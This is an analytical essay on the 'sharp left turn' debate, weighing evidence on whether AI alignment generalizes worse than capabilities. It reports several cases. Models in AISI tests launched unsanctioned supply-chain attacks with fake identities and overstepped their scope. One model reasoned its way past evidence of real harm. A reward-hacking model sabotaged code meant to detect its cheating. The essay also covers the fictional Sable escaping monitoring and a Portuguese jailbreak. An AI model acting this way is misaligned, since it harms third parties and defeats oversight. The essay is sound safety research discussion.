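Ngo also pointed out that any solution to alignment will exploit some difference between evolution and AI development, so it isn't enough to cite humans without examining those differences. Others have examined them in more detail.

One commenter under Soares's post objected that natural selection wasn't an attempt to align anyone, so its failure to do so is hardly surprising. A defender replied that it wasn't an attempt to produce chess players or nuclear physicists either, yet it produced both. Selection shaped both abilities and motives without foresight, but the abilities generalized far better, which suggests a real difference between them.

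The objector answered that "by default" had changed its meaning. Soares uses it for apes to mean what happens if nobody attempts alignment, but for AI to mean what happens if people attempt it and overlook certain difficulties. Failure without any attempt is weak evidence that an attempt would fail. The defender's reply is a fair argument for a lag, but it doesn't show that an attempt would fail, and the claim of near-certain failure depends on that.

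The AI researcher Quintin Pope goes further, arguing in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the human jump had a cause that AI developers have no reason to reproduce. Other animals learn a great deal in their lives but pass only genetic changes to the next generation. Humans got around this when they began to hand knowledge down through culture.

Pope roughly calculates that if a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survives in the culture, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. On this account, human brains improved smoothly, and the sudden acceleration came from removing a single bottleneck.

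AI developers have never had that bottleneck. They put most of their computing power into training one large model rather than millions of small ones that they delete almost immediately. Pope grants that they train each new model from scratch, but each leading model uses so much more computing power than the last that even perfect reuse of the earlier training would help only modestly.

To repeat what evolution did, a developer would have to build one learning process inside another and leave human values out of the inner process's objective. They would also have to give the inner process billions of times more optimization than the outer one and let it run unsupervised. Pope compares this to a car company that fits landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but other car makers can learn nothing about fuel tanks from them.

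Pope also objects to using condoms and ice cream as evidence of misalignment. He argues that people keep learning throughout their lives, so modern humans are not a system that evolution trained in one environment and then released into another. Ancient and modern humans are more like two copies of a system trained separately on different data, so we should expect them to behave differently. If Pope is right, evolution provides no example of trained goals failing in deployment, which would weaken the case for failure as well as the case for suddenness.

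Pope thinks a fast takeoff is possible, since AI systems might speed up AI research or seek out data that gives them new skills. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human jump, and thinks developers can study both in current systems. He also expects alignment methods to keep working as capabilities advance. He lists eight such methods alongside eleven recent capabilities advances, and expects some interference between them but nothing catastrophic for any pair. These are fairly easy cases, though, because most of the advances made training more efficient or more stable, and it is hard to see how more efficient training would by itself lead a model to resist its operators.

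Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, published a response to Pope in 2023. Byrnes left it out of his own discussion because he found that it mostly answered very specific points and offered few new positive arguments.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to draw detailed lessons from, but he thinks Pope leaves out most of what makes culture powerful. Pope covers how people produce ideas and pass them on. People also have to select the good ideas and build on them. Language models already take in huge quantities of human ideas, so if transmission alone explained culture's power, they would have made the big jump by now.

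Byrnes asks his readers to imagine mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody had given them new data, because they can tell when an idea makes sense, keep it, and use it to reach the next one. An AI that could do this in every field might go as far beyond present knowledge as present knowledge goes beyond that of ancient Egypt. When he wrote his review, Byrnes believed that publicly available models could not yet select and accumulate ideas in this way to any significant degree.

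Byrnes also rejects the idea that the human jump was a single event, the move from no science to some science. He is confident that an observer who last saw humans 100,000 years ago would be more shocked by a visit 100,000 years from now than by a visit today.

This is a strong reply to Pope on whether a large change still lies ahead, because Pope's calculation doesn't show that AI systems can already judge ideas and build on them. It gives much less support to the claim that the change will be sudden. Byrnes himself would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run, and he mentions a couple of years as a possibility.

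## The weak reading: alignment lags behind capabilities

The weak reading is that when AI systems meet situations unlike those in their training, their alignment tends to carry over less well than their capabilities. It omits the strong reading's claims of suddenness and near-certainty.

The words "tends to" make this a claim about a pattern. One model that behaves well in a new setting doesn't refute it, just as one tall woman doesn't refute the claim that men tend to be taller. The claim would be false if, across a fair sample of systems and new situations, trained conduct held up at least as well as trained skill. It concerns systems that somebody has tried to align, since nobody disputes that a system trained only for skill might behave badly.

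People have understood even this modest claim in at least three ways. In one forum exchange, a reader first took it to mean that skills such as forming accurate beliefs work in a wider range of environments than traits such as honesty. The reader then realized that the other person meant that training on many tasks with human feedback will produce general skills but won't produce robust honesty in the first place. In a separate argument, someone took "generalizes further" to mean "you get more of it for less work".

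### The need for a common measure

Suppose a company trains an AI system to keep the books of small shops and to ask a manager before it moves any money. The company then uses the system in a bank, where the share of entries it makes correctly falls from 98% to 90%, as does the share of transfers for which it asks permission first.

Both scores fell by the same amount, but this doesn't show that skill and obedience generalized equally far. The score for entries depends on how difficult the bank's accounts are, and the score for transfers depends on how much the system gains by not asking. Capabilities would seem to generalize less well if the accounts were harder, and alignment might seem to generalize less well if the manager took a week to reply.

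Ramana Kumar, an AI safety researcher, thought that Soares and Yudkowsky had not argued for their claim in much detail. In 2022 he collected nine arguments for it and seven against, many of which use different measures. Some concern how much information it takes to describe intelligence or good values. Another is that companies will put more effort into capabilities, because these bring in more money early on and because data about the world is cheaper than data about what people prefer. One argument against the claim is that alignment needs only a pointer to something the system already understands. For example, GPT-3, an early language model, cost millions of dollars to train, but fine-tuning it to summarize text cost only thousands.

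These arguments could all be correct. Good values might take longer to describe than intelligence and attract less investment, yet still be easy to add to a model that already understands people. But the arguments don't show whether those values would last in a new situation.

Other arguments on the list do conflict. Yudkowsky argues that reality doesn't correct bad goals, and Kumar includes the reply that training on human preferences does correct them. One commenter objected that this correction comes from a score, and a system that deceives its human raters gets a higher score. Another thought the difficulty was more fundamental, because people often can't tell where a problem arose even in hindsight.

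An opponent answered that people are inconsistent mainly in borderline cases and would reliably say that they don't want to die. The opponent added that AI assistants could help people understand complicated plans. The worried commenter replied that this would work only if helping people see through deception is easier than deceiving them in nearly every case, because a hostile system would look for the exceptions.

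If that worry is justified, it affects measurement too, because evaluators can't count the deceptions that fool them. A test could therefore make alignment seem to have carried over better than it did.

The clearest comparisons test a skill and a goal in the same situation. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, always placing the coin at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, often passing the coin on the way. It had kept its skill in the new levels without pursuing the intended goal. Kumar counts such demonstrations as weak evidence for the thesis. They show that this gap can occur, but not how common it is.

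### Judging outcomes and bringing them about

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks the tendency runs the other way. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), he starts from a passing remark in a technical paper. Developers who train a model with human feedback often use a *policy*, which produces answers, and a *reward model*, which scores them. The paper's authors guessed that the reward model usually generalizes better than the policy. Millidge thinks this is true of judging and acting in general, and gives several reasons:

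- Reward models are easy to build. Many are small networks, or even a single layer, attached to the large model that produces the answers.
- A judge can handle doubt by assuming that anything unfamiliar is bad. A system that has to act can't do that and still get much done.
- Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. Similarly, most people can tell whether an imagined future would be good, but very few could bring it about.
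- Young children know what they want, and when things have gone wrong, long before they can do much about it.
- Adults rarely mistake a bad situation for a good one. Their problems mostly come from not knowing what they want or not being able to get it.

He also thinks that language models learn human values almost for free, because people write about them so much.

The comparison with proofs is of limited help because there are exact rules for what counts as a proof but not for what counts as a good future. The small size of reward models is better evidence, but a single layer can be enough only because the large model underneath has already extracted most of the text's meaning. If that model represents a situation incorrectly, the layer on top will probably score it incorrectly too.

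Soares raised a larger difficulty with his example of chimps and squirrels, which is that understanding a goal doesn't make anyone adopt it. Millidge partly concedes this, saying he doesn't fully understand how developers could instil values in an agent that acts partly from trained habit. He also warns that a policy trained directly against a reward model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, particularly if the policy is more powerful, as it usually is in current systems.

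One of Millidge's defenders argued that data shapes what a model pursues as well as what it knows. On this view, a model that reads enough about human values will tend to adopt them, and the hard part is giving it the power to act on them. If the defender is right, the weak reading is probably false. Researchers can partly test this view by checking whether models that recognize a harm also avoid causing it.

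### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments on *emergent misalignment* show that conduct learned in one narrow task can spread to unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant providing code with security holes without mentioning them. When they then asked it a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

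The researchers also trained a model on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and that training had no such effect. The harm apparently came from what the examples implied about the assistant, not from the faulty code itself.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, 2025) reported a similar effect from more realistic training. Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on coding tasks where those cheats worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it did sharply worse on tests of misalignment. In 12% of runs, it tried to sabotage code intended to detect this kind of cheating. Further training with human feedback made it behave well in ordinary conversations, but it still misbehaved in tasks that involved using tools.

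Neither experiment tested whether alignment fails because a model becomes more capable, since in both the researchers trained the model on bad conduct. The results are even a problem for the view that dispositions generalize poorly, because the bad ones generalized remarkably well, and good ones might do the same with the right training. However, the weak reading does predict the kind of gap seen in Anthropic's experiment, where the better behaviour from feedback training did not carry over to the tool-based tasks, even though the model could do them.

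### An attack nobody requested

A test from September 2026 compares successive models more directly. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave three OpenAI models simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each challenge named a target and the parts of a network the model could attack. The internet was not on the list, although internet access appeared to be switched on.

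Most runs began with a long summary of earlier failures. In one scenario, the model had to read a file on a server that accepted only firmware with a valid digital signature, and the summary described about 20 dead ends. The researchers wanted to know whether a stuck model would attempt a *supply-chain attack*, breaking into a target by tampering with software it depends on.

No one suggested this to the models. In a typical run where the model carried out the whole attack, GPT-6 Astra noticed that the target used a piece of open-source software and looked up its maintainer. It wrote malicious code, created an account under a fake identity and asked the maintainer to accept the code, sometimes after sending harmless contributions to build trust. Another AI model simulated the maintainer and the rest of the internet, so no one was harmed. The researchers had also turned off Astra's cyber classifiers,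 the filters that normally block such activity.

They wrote 100 scenarios and ran each one five times, with a limit of 200 turns. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29.2% of runs, the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. These figures include attempts that the maintainer rejected. GPT-5.5 faced only some of the scenarios. Some runs also ended while a model was still stuck at an earlier stage, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

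On the ten scenarios that had most often provoked misbehavior from Astra in early testing, it reached the final stage in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions, it did so in 4 of 49. A careful human contractor wouldn't need that sentence, and four attacks after such a clear instruction are worrying. But Astra usually stayed within the limit once the instructions stated it.

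In the original version of those ten scenarios, Astra asked its operator for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. It always received the same automated reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. The older models, Sol and GPT-5.5, never asked for permission.

The rates don't measure how often Astra would do this in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke it. Astra also often suspected that it was in a simulation and sometimes gave that as a reason to attack. Souly and colleagues think this may explain part of the difference between the models, but they can't say how much. They add that attacking a target outside the permitted scope violates the model's instructions whether or not the target is real. Some of Astra's evidence for a simulation was also wrong. It once claimed that a string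 was fake because it had 63 characters, but the string had the correct 64.

### Ability and inclination

The rise from zero to 6% to 29% is not clear evidence that alignment gets worse as capabilities improve, because an attack takes ability as well as inclination. A model has to write working malicious code, get past tests designed to keep out bots, and obtain an email address before it can approach the maintainer.

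The chance that a model reaches the final stage is the chance that it starts an attack multiplied by the chance that it gets that far once it has started. Suppose two models each start an attack in 40% of runs, but one then gets past the obstacles 15% of the time and the other 73%. They will reach the final stage in 6% and 29% of runs. The whole difference comes from skill, since both models start attacks equally often.

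Astra is more skilled than Sol. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later AISI test on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Astra broke in on every completed run, while Sol never did. The difference is smaller on short tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra scored 100% and Sol 85% at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but that the two were almost equal at evading detection.

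One way to separate a model's ability from its inclination is to ask why it didn't go through with an attack. After Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people during a test in July 2026, AISI extended its evaluation to eight models. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) read the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked, known as chains of thought, and recorded the models' main reasons for not going through with an attack.

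| Model | Developer | Runs that reached the final stage | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
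| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail, so its score is weak evidence of good alignment. A more skilled version with the same inclinations might have attacked.

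The reasons also suggest that Sol and Astra didn't differ only in skill. Sol usually stopped because an attack was out of bounds, not because it couldn't carry one out. If that was why it stopped, Astra was probably more inclined to attack in these scenarios, although its suspicions about the simulation may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues call their classification indicative, since many transcripts contained a mixture of reasons, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour.

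### What Mythos 5 answered and what it did

Comparing a model's answers with its own actions avoids much of the problem of unequal skill. Järviniemi and colleagues did this by recreating the July incident in a simulation. They stopped Mythos 5's original attempt just before it submitted malicious code, then edited the summary of its work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. From that point, they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

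After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking, and it still attacked in every run the researchers observed with 16 edits in place. It stopped in most runs only when they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in 3 of 25.

This is a problem for the idea that good judgement will lead to good conduct. Mythos 5 could recognize the harm when someone asked, but that recognition didn't determine what it did during a long, difficult task. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. But the result depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models, all made by Anthropic.

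It is also some of the best evidence for the weak reading. The researchers suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may generalize less well to long, hard tasks than to direct questions. They couldn't confirm this without knowing how Anthropic had trained the model, and they studied only cybersecurity challenges.

The same investigation shows why capabilities can be hard to separate from alignment. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Mythos 5 made more of these clearly invalid arguments than any other model, including less capable Anthropic models, and every such argument favoured treating the maintainer as part of the simulation.

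Järviniemi and colleagues think this points to motivated reasoning, in which the model favours conclusions that let it finish its task. In Soares's OpenMind story, clear thinking carries over to new domains while the restraints fail. Here the model reasoned less accurately when an accurate conclusion would have hindered the task. A test could count this as a failure of capability or of alignment, and the choice would affect which one appeared to generalize further.

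### More capable models that behaved better

Several results point the other way. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. In simulations of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. A separate OpenAI safety overview reports that Astra was much less likely to make unauthorized transactions, lose data or get around controls in browsing and office work.

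OpenAI was assessing its own product. One critic also pointed out that less serious flags were almost exactly as common for Astra as for Sol, and suspected that OpenAI had trained away particular bad behaviours without fixing what caused them. Still, half as many serious flags is a real improvement if the simulation was accurate.

OpenAI and AISI could both be right. An everyday coding task is presumably closer to Astra's training than a nearly impossible challenge after 20 failed attempts. The weak reading would fit well if training improved Astra's conduct more in familiar work than under unfamiliar pressure. But neither organization measured how far its tasks were from the training data, so this is only one possible explanation. The cybersecurity challenges also gave Astra a stronger reason to break the rules, which could also explain the difference.

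The results for Anthropic's models are a further complication. Opus 4.8 reached the final stage in 8% of AISI's runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Opus 5.5 in none. The drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 was larger, from 60% to 0.3%. A lack of skill probably doesn't explain these drops, because the newer models mostly gave scope or harm as their reason for stopping. But the newer models were also better at recognizing that they were being tested for alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't confidently attribute the drops to better alignment.

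An earlier AISI study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), tested whether four models from 2025 would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company. It found no confirmed cases of sabotage.

Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment rose from "very low" in its system card for Claude Opus 5 to "low" in the one for Opus 5.5. This is poor evidence that alignment got worse. Risk depends on how much damage a system could do as well as on how likely it is to try, so a company could reasonably give a better-behaved model a higher risk rating because the model is more capable. Opus 5.5 also did slightly better than Opus 5 in AISI's simulation.

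### Evidence for a lag, but not for a threshold

The weak reading has fairly good support for long, difficult tasks in which breaking a rule would help a model succeed. Under those conditions, Mythos 5 did not act in line with its answers, and Anthropic's feedback training improved behavior in conversations but did not fix it in tasks that involved tools. As a general tendency, the weak reading is still unproven. Almost all the tests measure how badly a model behaves in a new situation but not how much skill it loses there, so they can't show whether its alignment or its skill carried over better. Results from Anthropic's newer models also suggest that developers can sometimes improve both together.

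None of the tests shows alignment collapsing at a threshold of capability. Three OpenAI models had rates of 0%, 6% and 29%, but three points can't distinguish a smooth curve from a jump. The curve would also have to separate skill from inclination. Mythos 5 had the highest rate, but its successor had one of the lowest, and a single sentence prevented most of Astra's attacks in the scenarios where it had attacked most.

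The closest thing to a sudden change is the sharp rise in misalignment in Anthropic's cheating experiment. It happened when the model learned to cheat, after researchers had described the cheats to it and rewarded it for using them. To support the strong reading, an experiment would have to follow one system as its general abilities grew, without training it to misbehave, and find that its alignment suddenly failed in demanding situations where it had previously held up.

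## The intermediate reading: a gradual change that cannot be undone

An AI system's alignment could fail permanently even if the failure took several years. On the intermediate reading, speed matters much less than whether current methods keep working as systems change, and whether people can repair the damage if those methods fail.

Two works from 2025 each make about half of this case. Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* explains how a gradual change could defeat alignment that had worked until then, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains why people might not get a second chance.

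### Open-ended autonomous learning

Byrnes defines the sharp left turn as the transition from AI systems without open-ended autonomous learning to systems that have it. A system learns autonomously if it keeps improving just by running longer, without anyone giving it new data or a better design. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess this way, by playing against itself in a simulator that could always determine who had won. Researchers can do something similar in mathematics with proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof.

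No program can check a business plan or a military strategy in the same way. In those fields a system would need what Byrnes calls discernment, the sense for good ideas that his locked-up mathematicians rely on. Discernment improves with practice even when nobody supplies the right answers.

Open-ended learning combines the steps that Byrnes thinks give human culture its power: generating ideas, selecting the good ones and accumulating them. A person who realizes that a belief is wrong can drop it for good, and a scientific community can leave it out of the next textbook. The chatbots available when Byrnes wrote could also notice mistakes, but a correction lasted only for that conversation unless developers retrained the model. This was one reason he thought the turn had not started, though he allowed that unreleased models might already be different.

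A system doesn't have to redesign itself to learn like this. Humans have roughly the same brains they had 100,000 years ago, when they made stone tools, and they have since built nuclear weapons.

A system that learns in this way also changes its own situation. Suppose a company trains an AI to design medicines, and the AI discovers a drug that makes people trust whoever gives it to them. Nobody trained the system on whether to use such a drug, because nobody knew the drug was possible. The system's skill carries over to the new situation because it can test ideas about any drug by experiment, but it can't learn by experiment whether using the drug is good.

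This resembles Yudkowsky's argument that contact with reality corrects a system's false beliefs but not its bad goals. Byrnes adds that the system itself keeps producing the unfamiliar situations. Many small discoveries can take it as far from anything its developers tested as one large discovery could.

### The story of Ev

Byrnes replaces evolution with an invented comparison that is closer to AI training. Ev is a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to be good at passing on their genes. She gives them an ability to learn and drives such as a taste for sugar and a dislike of pain. She tests groups of them in Africa, adjusts the design until they behave as she hoped, and then leaves them alone until 2025.

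When she returns, people are eating ice cream, playing video games and using contraception. Some take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Their brains and drives are still the ones she designed, so the changes came from what they learned and built. These changes accumulated gradually, and her design did not fail on any particular day.

Ev's tests could not have revealed the problem, because in ancient Africa the drives served her purpose well enough. They served it less well as people gained power over their surroundings. Byrnes says that if people consciously wanted to spread their genes, they would be bidding their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor.

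Katja Grace and the AI writer Jacob Cannell have both argued that natural selection did rather well with humans, and Byrnes considers whether Ev should be pleased. Humans haven't gone extinct, most of them still want children, and their descendants might settle other planets. Byrnes replies that it depends on what Ev wanted. If people replaced their DNA with a more durable molecule, she might be delighted or horrified. The story is equally consistent with both reactions, and Byrnes claims only that she would be surprised.

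The story makes it plausible only that slow learning can produce behaviour very different from what early tests showed, and such unexpected behaviour need not be catastrophic. Byrnes even considers building AIs with humanlike social and moral drives and accepting whatever they come to want, much as each generation hands the future to its children. He doesn't think current training leads to this by default.

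### Overnight or over a couple of years

An exchange in the comments under Byrnes's review shows how easily people can mean different things by "sharp left turn". One commenter was optimistic because developers describe what they want in far more detail than Ev did, and because AI systems should improve gradually. To support the claim about gradual improvement, the commenter cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the computing power needed for training rises as the 20th power of the desired accuracy, so that doubling accuracy would take about a million times as much.

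Byrnes took the commenter to be arguing that the turn would never happen because it hadn't happened yet. The commenter replied that the point was only about speed, since the phrase "sharp left turn" made them "picture something getting out of control overnight". If each model were only 10% more capable than the last, alignment methods that worked on one would probably work on the next.

Byrnes replied that he used the phrase to mean the start of open-ended autonomous learning, which "doesn't have to happen overnight". The commenter then reread Byrnes's bet that the transition would be more gradual than a single training run and found that it basically matched their own view.

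Each of them had used the phrase consistently, so neither was equivocating. But for several messages they seemed to disagree about whether an event would happen, when they were largely talking about different events. Ord's estimate is evidence against a sudden turn driven by computing power, but it gives us little evidence about whether a system that learns by itself will keep its original motives.

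One disagreement remained. The commenter would be surprised if a turn arrived without warning while progress was continuous, whereas Byrnes said that observing today's models can't settle how a system's motives will hold up after the turn. Byrnes is right that we can't learn what open-ended learning does to a model's motives by studying a model that lacks it. But if the transition takes a couple of years, some systems will be partly capable of such learning along the way, and their behaviour should be informative, which makes a gradual turn easier to study than a sudden one.

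### Correcting alignment step by step

The main objection to the intermediate reading, which a commenter put to Soares, is that if change is gradual, developers can correct each failure as it appears. Ev never did this, and Byrnes agrees that close supervision "really changes the mental image".

Another commenter suggested that the danger depends on how far a system can drift between corrections. Byrnes granted that continuous realignment would "definitely eliminate" sharp-left-turn-type problems if AIs always had basically the same concepts, powers and ways of thinking as their supervisors. He called that assumption dubious.

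It is nearly true of how people used AI when he wrote. People could stay involved in every step because the models needed someone to select and accumulate ideas for them. Byrnes expects developers to eventually build systems that don't need this help. An AI that ran a company, for example, would have to keep working out new things in areas nobody could list beforehand.

Supervisors might then understand much less than the system. One commenter proposed that they could still ask what would happen under a particular plan and judge the answer by their own values. Byrnes replied that the system would have to choose which facts to mention and which comparisons were fair, and that these choices also depend on values. He said that nobody is in control if the AI has the understanding and the humans have the good judgement.

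AI could also help with alignment research. Byrnes accepts that AI tools might make human researchers perhaps 50% more productive. But he thinks a tenfold improvement, or replacing the researchers altogether, would require the autonomous learners whose alignment is in doubt. He thinks it would be a mistake to rely on those learners to solve alignment, because they would need to be aligned first.

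This is a good reply to plans that wait for AI to take over the whole job. It is weaker against plans that use partly autonomous systems during the transition, because a gradual change would produce such systems, and they might be useful before they became dangerous.

Byrnes also favours testing systems before release, but doesn't expect it to give much confidence. He has seen a great deal of human behaviour and is still "radically uncertain" about what humanity will be like in the future. He also takes little comfort in developers being able to give a system the intended goal explicitly, which Ev failed to do. At most, he says such plans are "not completely certain to cause human extinction". The goal would have to survive repeated waves of new ideas, including the system's ideas about itself, and the plans he discusses don't rely on correcting it later.

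The rest of his answer is a cynical prediction that people will squander the couple of years a gradual transition might provide. If he is right, alignment could fail because developers didn't use that time to find better methods. This prediction is about how companies and governments behave, so evidence about how goals generalize can't confirm or refute it.

Some of his pessimism comes from doubting that obedient AIs would be enough for a good future, since governments already fund research on dangerous viruses that might escape from a laboratory, and they would presumably give obedient AIs reckless orders too. This worry is serious, but it isn't about alignment failing, so it doesn't support any reading of the sharp left turn.

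Byrnes gives several reasons why supervision might fall behind a system that keeps learning. He says much less about why people couldn't stop the system once they noticed, though the intermediate reading depends on both claims.

### What *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires

Yudkowsky and Soares's book is about superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans at essentially all mental tasks. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* quotes the book's thesis that everyone will die if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. The thesis is conditional on methods but not on speed.

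The book also says, "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." This implies a point after which humans can no longer correct or stop a misaligned system. The first critical try is the first time anyone runs a system that could defeat human correction, and if that system is misaligned, nobody can repair the mistake.

Gradual growth in capabilities can still lead to a point of no return, just as the ice on a lake can thin a little every day until someone who crosses it daily falls through.

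In *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of the book for Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier argued that the authors need more than this. Without "some radical discontinuity", she found it very hard to believe that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail. She reported that Yudkowsky had responded to an earlier version of her essay by saying he doesn't believe his arguments depend on a fast takeoff.

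Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He thinks that an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build ever smarter AIs, is at least somewhat likely, but that the book's argument works without one. The argument also doesn't need a single dominant AI. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they could have told a story about thousands of superhuman AIs waiting for the right day to act, and their online supplement says it is hard to predict whether one AI will dominate.

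Much of the dispute concerns the story they did tell. In it, a company called Galvanic builds an AI named Sable, which can become much smarter by using more chips at once. Galvanic runs it overnight for 16 hours on difficult mathematics problems. During the run, Sable develops a way of thinking that the company's monitoring tools don't recognize. It then influences its own training so that its plan to escape survives in later versions, which eventually take over the world.

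According to Harms, the authors deliberately limited how much Sable could improve itself, so it becomes vastly superintelligent only after humanity has lost control. In the comments under his post, Collier conceded that her language about an intelligence explosion had been too extreme, but she still thought the book needed "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the dangerous AI and earlier systems. In her reading of the story, Sable wakes up overnight with a completely new ability and desire to escape.

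One of the book's defenders answered her by citing the text. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI models had already been thinking about avoiding retraining since 2024. Sable was the first one smart enough to make a plan that worked. The engineers had also designed it to reason in lists of numbers instead of English, and the defender thought its other technical advances were comparable to those between real generations of models.

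Another commenter thought a corrected version of Collier's point still held, because Sable's new way of thinking makes it more capable and defeats the monitoring at the same time, which is a sudden jump. But the commenter noted that the story could work without a sudden jump, since an update might disrupt the monitoring without making the AI any smarter.

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) made a similar complaint about the technique that lets Sable use more chips. He called it a deus ex machina that replaces many slowly improving AIs with a story in which "one AI suddenly flips from safe to dangerous at a specific moment". He suspected Yudkowsky and Soares think people would waste any extra time, but he also thought they really imagine an AI becoming frightening too fast for anyone to notice. He still didn't understand why they believed this after arguing with them, so he referred readers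 to Soares's essay on the sharp left turn.

Alexander and Collier are right that Sable's story is fairly sudden, which makes it a poor illustration of gradual danger. But the story is more sudden than the argument requires. The argument requires a point of no return and a reason to think that alignment methods will be inadequate when it comes, and both are possible without a discontinuity.

Their reason for the second part is that capabilities are "deep" and safeguards are "shallow tricks". Companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and as late as 2024, users could get around the training by asking in Portuguese. The training failed to generalize without any jump in capability, but people noticed the failure and survived it. Collier objected that calling one side deep and the other shallow assumes the conclusion, and she asked how anyone could recognize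 a deep solution.

### Whether gradual progress gives more than one chance

Collier wrote in her review that if progress is continuous, "it follows that we'll have more than one shot at the goal". Harms didn't see how it follows. He compared the situation to an asteroid discovered late on its way to Earth. Engineers already have spacecraft and a lot of experience using them, which can help, but they still get only one attempt to deflect the asteroid because failure would be permanent.

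Likewise, Harms thinks researchers could learn something from an AI that tried to take over and failed, but wouldn't gain experience with one strong enough to succeed. He agrees that a long period with weaker systems would help.

Collier answered that the level of intelligence an AI would need to take over the world isn't fixed, because it depends on how people and other AIs respond and on practical obstacles. The biologists she had spoken to were very skeptical that an AI could carry out the bioengineering in such stories without many slow experiments. So there could be a wide range of systems that outperform human experts but still can't defeat everyone else.

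Another commenter rejected the idea that there would be a single system to get right. If parents began to use genetic engineering, the commenter said, each generation might be slightly smarter and healthier than the last and gradually take over the important jobs. Nobody could point to the moment when someone built "the superhuman". In the same way, AIs might take over more and more of the world's work while developers fixed the faults in each version, as Microsoft did with its hostile Bing chatbot, Sydney.

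A defender of the book replied that its argument is about the first "sufficiently critical try", whatever kind of system that involves. To reject the argument, a gradualist must claim either that people will be able to contain a misaligned system at every stage, or that by the time they can't, they will be good enough at alignment to succeed on the first attempt. Both are possible, but neither follows from gradual progress alone.

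Gradual change could also bring the point of no return forward. Another commenter suggested that it might come long before any AI openly takes power, because societies become less willing to stop AI development as they become more dependent on AI. Others in the discussion had estimated that AI accounted for more than 10% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and one had used AI's economic importance as an argument against banning further development. The commenter who made the suggestion doubted that AI had been this important five years earlier. Such dependence can grow without any jump in capabilities, although it makes stopping expensive rather than impossible.

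How much time gradual progress would provide is uncertain. The philosopher Will MacAskill, another critic of the book, expects no sudden leap to godlike AI. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, it will produce three to five years of progress, at current rates, in one year. At that pace, developers who wanted to correct alignment at every step would have to work several times faster than they do now.

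MacAskill objects mainly to the authors' confidence. Their defenders say that present alignment research is insufficient, not irrelevant. He asks how anyone can be so sure of that, given that researchers may have help from AIs of roughly human ability and may be able to gain time by keeping misaligned ones under control. He doesn't claim that the work will be sufficient, though someone replied that he should explain why he is confident that it will be. He has put the risk of an AI takeover at 1 to 10%, and he can consistently think that alignment might fail while denying that it almost certainly will.

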